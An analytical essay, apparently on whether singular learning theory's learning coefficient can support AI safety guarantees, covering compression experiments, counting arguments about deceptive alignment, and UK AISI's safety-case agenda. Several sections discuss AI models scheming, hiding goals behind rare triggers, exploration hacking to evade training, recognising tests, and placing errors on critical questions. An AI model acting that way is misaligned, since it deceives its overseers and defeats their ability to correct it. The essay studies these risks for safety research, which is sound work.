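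This theorem links λ to description length, but only for descriptions written in the model's own code. That code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that occupy more parameter volume. In the model a³ + b·x⁴, it therefore describes x⁴ in about 4.4 fewer bits than the constant function at 10,000 examples. The theorem makes Skalse's distinction precise but doesn't remove it. λ would indicate simplicity in a sense that doesn't depend on the model only if the architecture also gave short codes to functions with short programs.

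### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many points in training, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest model is well beyond the 100-million-parameter language models that Hitchcock and Hoogland mention.

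The main test was quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. For each checkpoint, the test measured the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose with λ̂, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints. The experiments also exclude everything after step 90,000, because training appeared unstable after that.

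Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, networks with higher λ̂ mostly needed to keep more parameters, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Random noise proportional to each weight did more damage when λ̂ was higher, as expected. The effect of fixed-size noise had a more complicated relationship with λ̂, perhaps because the weights changed size during training.

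The high R² is less informative than it looks because λ̂ and the number of levels both rise as training continues, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training would be strongly correlated. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. A better test would compare networks with the same loss and amount of training but different λ̂.

The argument that connects λ to quantisation is also informal. It predicts that a network with d parameters needs

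b = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight to keep the increase in loss below ε. To derive this, Urdshals and colleagues require the volume of a rounding cell to be no larger than the volume of low-loss parameters. But the cell can have the right volume and the wrong shape. Take the loss w₁² with w₂ free and ε = 0.0001. The volume condition allows a spacing of 0.1 in each direction, ignoring constants. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. The free direction doesn't help, because the same spacing applies to both weights.

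The predicted numbers are also far from the measured ones. With λ̂ = 500, a billion parameters and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, whereas the quantisation method can't use fewer than two. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to λ, but the straight lines in the experiment show the number of levels, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. The two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

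The estimates of λ also have problems, several of which Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. They used nβ = 30 and only 100 to 200 sampling steps per chain, and their estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. They list such unrealistic values for large networks among the serious problems with current practice. At nβ = 30, a λ̂ of 100 means that the sampled networks have an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained one, so the typical probability they assign to the correct next token is about 28 times lower. The experiments therefore show that networks more sensitive to one kind of disturbance are usually more sensitive to another. This supports using λ̂ to compare checkpoints of one model, but it isn't evidence that λ̂ measures program length.

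### Turing machines with reading errors

*Programs as Singularities*, by Murfet and Will Troiani, studies the relation for actual programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer controlled by a table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal machine can run any such table by reading it as data. Murfet and Troiani let each entry have a probability of being misread. These probabilities are the continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is a point where they are all zero.

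Near a program that gives correct answers, the loss has the same λ as H(w), the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. To second order, H depends on influence functions. The influence function gᵢ(x) counts the ways in which one misreading of entry i changes the answer on input x, and

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2·E[gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The minimum is an ordinary bowl only if these functions are linearly independent, which means that every entry affects the answers in its own way. Murfet and Troiani claim that typical programs are far from this.

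Error correction can lower λ, even though it usually makes a program longer and more complicated. Suppose a single misreading of an entry never changes the answer but two misreadings can. If the probability of a misreading is δ, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to δ², so H grows as δ⁴ instead of δ². The direction in which δ varies then contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. The posterior can therefore give different weights to two programs that compute the same function, and it may give more weight to the more robust one than to the shorter one.

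The results apply to yes-or-no questions, with a fixed set of symbols and states, a fixed number of steps and a finite set of inputs. The singularity also depends on the choice of universal machine and on how the errors enter its calculations. Murfet and Troiani regard λ as a starting point because they expect the smaller terms in the free energy to matter for programs.

The finite set of inputs matters for safety. A table with three symbols and four states has 12 rows and 84 parameters. If a correct program uses only five rows on the given inputs, the other seven can contain anything, and λ is at most 17.5, compared with 42 for a regular model. Changing those seven rows would not change this upper bound, even though they may determine what the program does on all other inputs.

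### Bushnaq's argument for unfamiliar inputs

In the post *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq tries to connect the theory to algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs. He derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning in neural networks. Unlike the λ/n result, this bound also covers inputs outside the training distribution.

A simple counting argument, which some call the padding argument, explains why degenerate parameters might favour short programs. Suppose that every code has N bits and the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program. A program of length K then leaves N − K bits free, so 2^(N−K) codes run it, a fraction 2^(−K) of all codes. A program that is 20 bits shorter gets about a million times as many codes. A uniform prior over codes therefore favours short programs, as does Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that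 weights every program by its length. The comment *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* (RLCT is another name for λ) describes singular learning theory as a way to study this effect quantitatively in continuous models.

The argument depends on the network being able to run programs and ignore the leftover parameters. In a dialogue about an earlier version, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Bushnaq requires the network to roughly approximate a universal Turing machine with limited computing power, and he admits that his argument involves a lot of hand-waving. The polynomial learner doesn't meet this requirement, which explains why it can favour x⁴. According to a footnote in the dialogue, a short program can take a long time to run, and a network of fixed depth may then need a very large circuit to compute the same function. Networks might therefore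 favour small circuits more than short programs.

A standard argument gives a bound that holds for any inputs. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives prior weight 2^(−K) to parameters that always predict correctly. It then assigns probability at least 2^(−K) to any sequence of correct answers, so its total loss over the sequence is at most K bits. It loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so it does this fewer than K times, whatever the inputs and their order.

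With K = 100, that allows up to 99 serious mistakes, and one of them could happen on the first unfamiliar input. The learner must also see the correct answer after each prediction and update on it. A network whose weights stay fixed after training could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. "Correctly" here means matching whichever function produced the answers, so if the designers' labels were wrong in some situations, the bound would favour a function that reproduces those errors.

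### The same λ for different behaviour

Both λ and its estimates depend on the distribution of the data. Suppose that an agent in the coin game chooses its direction by

output = (1 − c)·(direction of the right-hand end) + c·(direction of the coin).

Suppose an agent has a parameter c, and it moves right when c = 0 and toward the coin when c = 1. While the coin is always at the right-hand end, these directions are the same, so c doesn't affect the loss. Both agents, and all the mixtures between them, have the same learning coefficient λ. The coefficient reflects the fact that c can vary without changing the loss, but not how c affects the agent's behavior when the coin is moved.

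Suppose that the coin is elsewhere in one level in a million, and that the error there is (1 − c)². The loss is then 0.000001·(1 − c)², only the coin-seeking agent is optimal, and c contributes 1/2 to its exact λ. But after 10,000 examples, the agent that moves right would lose only about 1 per cent of its posterior weight relative to the coin-seeker. The estimate would barely change either, since with nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, c would contribute about 0.009 to λ̂ for the coin-seeker. Inputs too rare to have much effect on the posterior or the estimate can therefore change the exact λ abruptly.

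Two functions that agree on the training data can also have different values of λ, for example because one needs more weights to produce the training outputs. The difference then reflects how the network produces those outputs and may be unrelated to how the functions behave on other inputs. A developer could estimate λ on a wider set of inputs, but would first have to decide which inputs to include and what the right answers are.

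The same problem affects compression. Urdshals and colleagues note that a compression scheme is always relative to a particular loss and dataset, and that much of a language model's capacity may store memorised text irrelevant to a given ability. A rarely used ability, or a harmful response to a rare prompt, could therefore have almost no effect on a λ̂ computed from ordinary text. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, most current alignment methods work by changing the training data distribution. A λ̂ computed on the old distribution would then no longer describe the trade-off in training.

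## Turning a simplicity assumption into a hypothesis a guarantee can rest on

Researchers who disagree about whether training will produce deceptive AI systems often share the premise that training favors simple solutions. They reach opposite conclusions because they mean different things by "simple". A safety guarantee can't rest on this premise until someone states it precisely enough to test.

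### Simplicity in arguments about deception

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of AI model that understand exactly what their designers want and behave perfectly in training. The first has the designers' goals built in. The second has a pointer to those goals, roughly "whatever these people want". The third, the deceptive model, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change it. Since all three behave identically in training, Hubinger concludes that inductive bias determines which one training produces, and he examines two accounts of that bias.

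In one account, the result depends heavily on the path a run takes. For example, copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. Hubinger then compares the steps that lead to each kind of model. Correcting the pointer takes many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last. Turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a single small change, and it improves performance at once because the model now has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

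In the other account, which Hubinger finds slightly more likely, nearly all runs reach the same solution, "the simplest according to some set of inductive biases". *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of the talk, states more bluntly that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones and that gradient descent therefore favours them.

This step needs a definition of "simple". Hubinger calls the deceptive model simple because its weights don't have to store what the designers want as a goal. The model can work this out from its general knowledge whenever it acts, which takes extra computation but no extra weights. It is therefore simpler in the information it stores but more complex in the computation it needs. The learning coefficient λ is closer to a measure of stored information, because it depends on how precisely the weights must be set and not on how long the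 computation takes. Hubinger also cites the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, which are evidence that training favours solutions with large volumes but don't show whether deceptive models have large volumes.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a related argument from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith calls a deceptive model of this kind a schemer. The argument is that a schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, while other models need fairly specific goals to do so. There are therefore "more" schemers, and "other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer". Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which gives scheming substantial weight because it seems able to arise in many ways, though he admits it is not especially principled.

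*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern of counting arguments as follows. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. "More" is undefined here, and the conclusion depends on what counts as one item.

Belrose and Pope show this with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples. Almost none of them gets half of the other sums right. If every function were equally likely, the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalised.

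Several commenters replied that the argument should count parameter settings, not functions. Simple functions have more settings, so this count is consistent with generalisation and becomes another measure of simplicity. Counting settings also makes the argument depend on numbers that nobody has. Suppose an aligned model must fix 100 bits to point at the designers' goal, while a schemer can leave those bits random but must fix 40 others for long-term planning and concealment. Schemers then fill 2⁶⁰ times as much of the space as aligned models. If planning and concealment instead take 130 bits, aligned models fill 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as much as schemers. One commenter argued that any powerful system will need most of this planning ability anyway, so it shouldn't count against schemers.

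Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simplicity". If a simple hypothesis is one with a short description, and the language is chosen to give likely hypotheses short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely". Yet their own case against scheming also relies on an informal notion of simplicity. They point out that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. But a schemer that waits for a cue found in one input in a billion would be almost exactly as smooth on average as an honest model. Useful behaviour can also depend on small cues, such as the word "not" in a question. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but don't derive this figure from any measured bias.

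Both sides could restate their views as predictions about λ. If a schemer's behaviour in training doesn't depend on the content of its goal, the parameters that encode the goal can vary, which lowers λ. Concealment requires other parameters to be set precisely, which raises λ. Neither Hubinger nor Belrose and Pope estimate the size of these effects.

### Four hypotheses

The following hypotheses are a reconstruction of what a guarantee based on λ would need, and do not come from the works cited. They assume fixed data, architecture, optimiser and number of training steps, and apply only to solutions whose training loss is within a stated distance of the lowest. These solutions are divided into regions, and λ_min is the lowest learning coefficient of any region.

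1. **Selection.** If a run has settled in a region, the probability that this region's λ is within Δ of λ_min is at least 1 − p.
2. **Time.** A run settles within the training steps used with probability at least 1 − q.
3. **Measurement.** Every estimate λ̂ used in the comparison is within e of the true λ.
4. **Margin.** Every unsafe region has a λ more than Δ above λ_min.

If selection, time and margin all hold, the probability that a run ends in an unsafe region is at most p + q. Checking the margin requires the measurement hypothesis. Two estimates can each be wrong by up to e, so the measured gap between safe and unsafe solutions must exceed Δ + 2e. In the earlier example, an error of 0.001 in the loss had an effect of 9. If e is 9 and Δ is 5, the measured gap must exceed 23.

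To test selection, researchers could train many copies of a network from different random starting points, group the results by behaviour on a wide range of inputs, and estimate λ for each group. To check whether a lower λ was available, they would also need other solutions with nearly equal loss, found by posterior sampling or altered training. The hypothesis fails if settled runs end outside the stated range of λ more often than p. About 300 runs without an exception would support a p of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while a p of one in a million would require about three million runs. So far, the solutions common under SGD in small classifiers have mostly been common under the posterior too, but the match is much weaker when the labels are noisy.

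The same question is open for even smaller networks. Levine poses a one-dimensional version of the coin game in which the coin's position is random in a fraction of training episodes, and asks for the probability, over random initial weights, that a two-layer network moves right when the coin is elsewhere. For linear policies, a theorem gives the answer, which depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the initial weights. For nonlinear networks of finite width, the problem is unsolved even when the width is two and the coin never moves.

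A test of the time hypothesis would continue some runs far beyond the planned number of steps and start others in regions with a high λ. If more than a fraction q of the continued runs moved to another region, the hypothesis would be false. Theory offers little support for the hypothesis, since changing the form of the noise in one two-parameter example increased the time to approach a low-λ region from thousands of steps to millions.

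The measurement hypothesis can be tested by comparing λ̂ with exact values in networks of similar size and type, and any error above e refutes it. Estimates have tracked exact values well in deep linear networks, but nobody has exact values for language models. The hypothesis must also specify which loss λ refers to, because all exact fits can have the same λ for the empirical loss.

To test the margin, researchers would collect safe and unsafe solutions with near-equal loss and estimate λ for each. Finding a single unsafe solution with a λ as low as that of the safe ones would refute the margin. The main evidence for it comes from one image classifier that was deliberately trained to make mistakes and ended with a smaller estimated volume than an ordinary one.

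The regions' losses have to be very close for the posterior to favour the region with the lowest λ. With 10,000 examples, a λ that is lower by 10 makes up for a loss that is only 0.0092 higher.

### When the misaligned solution is simpler

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a case in which λ favours the wrong solution. Region U of parameter space contains a simple but misaligned solution, and region V contains a complex but aligned one. The training data specify the aligned behaviour perfectly, so V has the lower loss. By the trade-off between loss and λ described earlier, and if the smaller terms cancel, the posterior puts more probability on U as long as n/log n is below the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. For example, if the aligned solution has a λ that is 1,000 higher and a loss that is 0.001 lower, the posterior favours the misaligned one up to about 17 million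 examples. If the loss difference is only 0.0001, perhaps because the two solutions differ on a tenth as many inputs, that threshold rises to about 191 million. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the misaligned solution however many examples there are.

The margin hypothesis is false in that last case, and also when the losses are close enough to count as near-equal. The other hypotheses then work against safety, because a training process that reliably finds the lowest λ will produce the misaligned model.

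Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned solutions to be complex because human values involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A rule that follows the specification on most training inputs could use fewer effective parameters. They add that developers often compress trained models to run on phones or robots, which also trades some accuracy for lower complexity. A model could therefore lose some of its aligned behaviour after training.

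Their example includes no measurements of λ for aligned or misaligned models. It also applies to training only if SGD shifts between solutions during a run as the posterior does when n grows. They cite the regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues as evidence, but in those networks the simpler, temporary solution was the one that worked on new tasks. In the mouse-and-cheese game, by contrast, the policy with lower λ̂ headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Whether the safer solution is simpler therefore depends on the task, so a developer would have to establish the margin for each training setup.

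A developer could try to change the comparison by changing the data. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem in the original coin experiment. With those episodes included, moving right no longer has nearly the same loss as going to the coin, so the guarantee doesn't have to rely on λ to exclude it. But a developer can add such episodes only for a failure that someone has thought of.

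### Unsafe solutions that nobody has found

Researchers can estimate λ only at a solution they have, such as the one training reached. But the margin hypothesis covers every unsafe solution with near-equal loss, including those that no run has produced.

Researchers can make some unsafe solutions deliberately, as Scherlis and Belrose did with their poisoned image classifier. Belrose and Pope describe similar networks made by Tom Goldstein and colleagues. These had near-perfect training accuracy but got less than 53 per cent of test images right, about the same as guessing, while networks trained with SGD got 98.5 per cent right. Many of the networks that did badly on the test were close in parameter space to the ones SGD found. Researchers could use similar methods to build models with a hidden goal and then compare their λ̂ with that of ordinary models.

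This test can refute the margin hypothesis but can't confirm it. Building a hundred unsafe models with a high λ would not rule out another unsafe solution with a low λ. The method used to build them may even favour high values, since the extra training objective requires the network to fit something the ordinary objective does not.

To confirm the hypothesis, mathematicians would need a lower bound on λ that holds for all unsafe solutions. Kurumadani's bounds are upper bounds, so they could show that a safe solution is simple but not that every unsafe one is complex. At any known minimum, λ is at least half the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards. Extending this bound to solutions nobody has found would require a proof that unsafe behaviour always needs at least a certain number of such directions. No one has a mathematical definition of unsafe behaviour that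 would allow such a proof for a language model.

Even a correct margin may be too small if there are very many unsafe regions, which is why Carlsmith's count of possible goals matters. Suppose there are N separate unsafe regions, each with a λ that is g higher than the safe region's. If the losses and constants are equal, each has n^(−g) times the safe region's weight, so their combined weight is less than the safe region's only if g exceeds log N/log n. For 2¹⁰⁰ unsafe regions and a million examples, g must be above about 5. A modest difference in λ can therefore outweigh an enormous number of possible goals. But if a schemer's goal can vary continuously without changing the loss, its variants form a single region with a lower λ, which reduces the margin.

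Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a measurement called a susceptibility, which doesn't require having an unsafe solution in advance. It is the rate at which some property of a model, averaged over the posterior near the trained weights, changes when the training distribution changes slightly, for example when one kind of text becomes more common. One question in the AISI learning theory agenda is whether susceptibilities could reveal what change in training data would produce a given change in behaviour. This could expose an unsafe solution close to the trained one, but it relies on a first-order approximation for small changes. For larger changes, Hoogland suggests calculating higher-order terms and hopes that a few will be enough.

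### Safety cases that assume convergence

A safety case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team plans to outline such arguments and fund work on the gaps in them. The team concentrates on honesty, because a deceptive system could hide information that matters for safety. It wants to use asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity.

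Its main example is debate, a training game in which the winning strategy is supposed to be giving honest and accurate answers. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
- Their behaviour stays similar after deployment.
- It is safe enough if they are correct most of the time.

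The proof would apply only to a system that had reached an equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy. Like the first claim, the selection and time hypotheses connect a theorem about ideal learning to what a real training run produces.

There is another gap besides convergence. UK AISI says that, based on theory, we shouldn't expect current debate methods to reach approximate honesty, because a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute. A newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, is meant to solve this by changing how the debaters break claims into parts, but it needs further assumptions about how stable arguments are.

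*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains why evidence of convergence is hard to get. Proofs that SGD converges efficiently cover convex losses, which have no separate basins, but neural network losses aren't convex. A flat loss curve isn't enough either, because the model may be exploration hacking, which means avoiding actions that training would reward so that training can't reinforce them.

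Training can appear to have finished even though a much better policy exists. Suppose a policy chooses the better of two actions with probability q, this action earns one extra unit of reward, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing it. The expected reward then rises with the parameter at a rate of q(1 − q). If q is one in a billion, the slope is about one billionth, and the policy tries the better action about once in a billion attempts.

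Pfau suggests that singular learning theory might help by identifying directions in which to perturb the weights. If performance stayed the same under those perturbations, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking. He adds that the field is "pretty far from such results". The learning coefficient could also give false reassurance. In the example with two actions, small changes to the parameter barely alter the reward, so the parameter would add almost nothing to λ̂, and a low estimate could be a symptom of exploration hacking. The perturbations would have to be large enough to make the model try the action it had been avoiding.

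Several questions in AISI's learning theory agenda correspond to the four hypotheses: which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, how much generalisation depends on random initial weights, and whether developers can monitor the relevant quantities with little compute during training. The agenda also suggests using the loss and local learning coefficients as variables to map the different kinds of solution. Another of its questions is whether learning coefficients could predict changes in a model's honesty.

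AISI also hypothesizes that truthful explanations in debate might form a smaller and more consistent set than deceptive ones, so the volume of false arguments would shrink faster than the volume of true ones as debaters check each other against more rules. AISI asks for a formal version and an experiment. The hypothesis has the same structure as the margin hypothesis, but it concerns volumes of arguments rather than parameters, so measuring λ wouldn't test it.

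### Errors that a model can choose

Even if training converges, UK AISI expects learning theory to guarantee honest answers in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Standard theory treats the remaining errors as if they were randomly distributed among the inputs. In the worst case for safety, a capable model can choose which inputs the errors fall on.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and users ask a million questions, of which 1,000 are critical. The guarantee allows 1,000 errors. If the errors fall at random, about one will be on a critical question. But a model that controls where the errors fall could answer every critical question dishonestly and still meet the guarantee.

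A preference for low λ doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a solution misbehaves on one training input in a million and incurs one extra unit of loss each time. With a million examples, its total loss is about 1 higher than that of a solution that never misbehaves, while each unit of λ adds 13.8 to the free energy. The posterior therefore favours the misbehaving solution if its λ is lower by more than about 0.07. No current estimate of λ for a language model is precise enough to detect a difference that small.

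Training on new cases during deployment limits the average error, but individual errors can still occur. For high-stakes uses, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response has a direct effect. This would help with scattered mistakes, but less with a model that gives the same dishonest answer every time. AISI's open problems include how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment, how to limit what a system can do when it fails, and how a system could decline risky questions while its overseers still learn from them.

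### Whether safety needs this theory

Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland works, argues that the theory is necessary. Hoogland compares AI with early steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error before anyone understood heat. In 1817, a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and called for better theory. Thermodynamics followed decades later. Hoogland likens AI guardrails to the safety valves and capability evaluations to the pressure tests, and doubts that evaluations alone will be enough.

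The history also supports his opponents, because the committee could recommend useful precautions long before thermodynamics existed. The analogy is stronger where testing can't reproduce the dangerous conditions. An engineer can put a boiler under more pressure than it will face in use, but a scheming model may recognise a test and behave well. Hoogland also accepts that the theory models SGD as an idealised Bayesian process and that this leaves a gap between the theory and actual training. His approach is to derive predictions from the ideal process and check them in networks trained with SGD.

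Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. One is that the theory is unnecessary, because machine learning has reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how networks generalise, and empirical alignment methods may continue to work. They reply that theory becomes important when engineers push a technology far outside its normal conditions, and that advanced AI could create such conditions itself. This is a reason to distrust extrapolation from current models, but it is not evidence that developers need singular learning theory in particular.

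The other objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach, and that effort is better spent on safeguards in deployment and on policy. In reply, they point to sparse autoencoders, a fairly simple method for separating a network's internal activity into more readable parts, which researchers have used to find interpretable structure in large language models. They concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may still be intractable. Finding readable structure is also different from obtaining the numbers in the four hypotheses. The hardest numbers to obtain are probably the lower bound on λ for undiscovered unsafe solutions and the probability of outcomes too rare to sample.

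UK AISI thinks tests of current models may be too weak to ensure sufficient safety and full formal verification may be too hard, so it would combine asymptotic guarantees with evaluations of models' behaviour and internal workings. A simplicity hypothesis would then be only one part of the safety case. But combining different kinds of evidence helps less if they fail together. A scheming model would deliberately pass behavioural evaluations, so the argument that a model isn't scheming would have to come from theory and from evidence about its internals.
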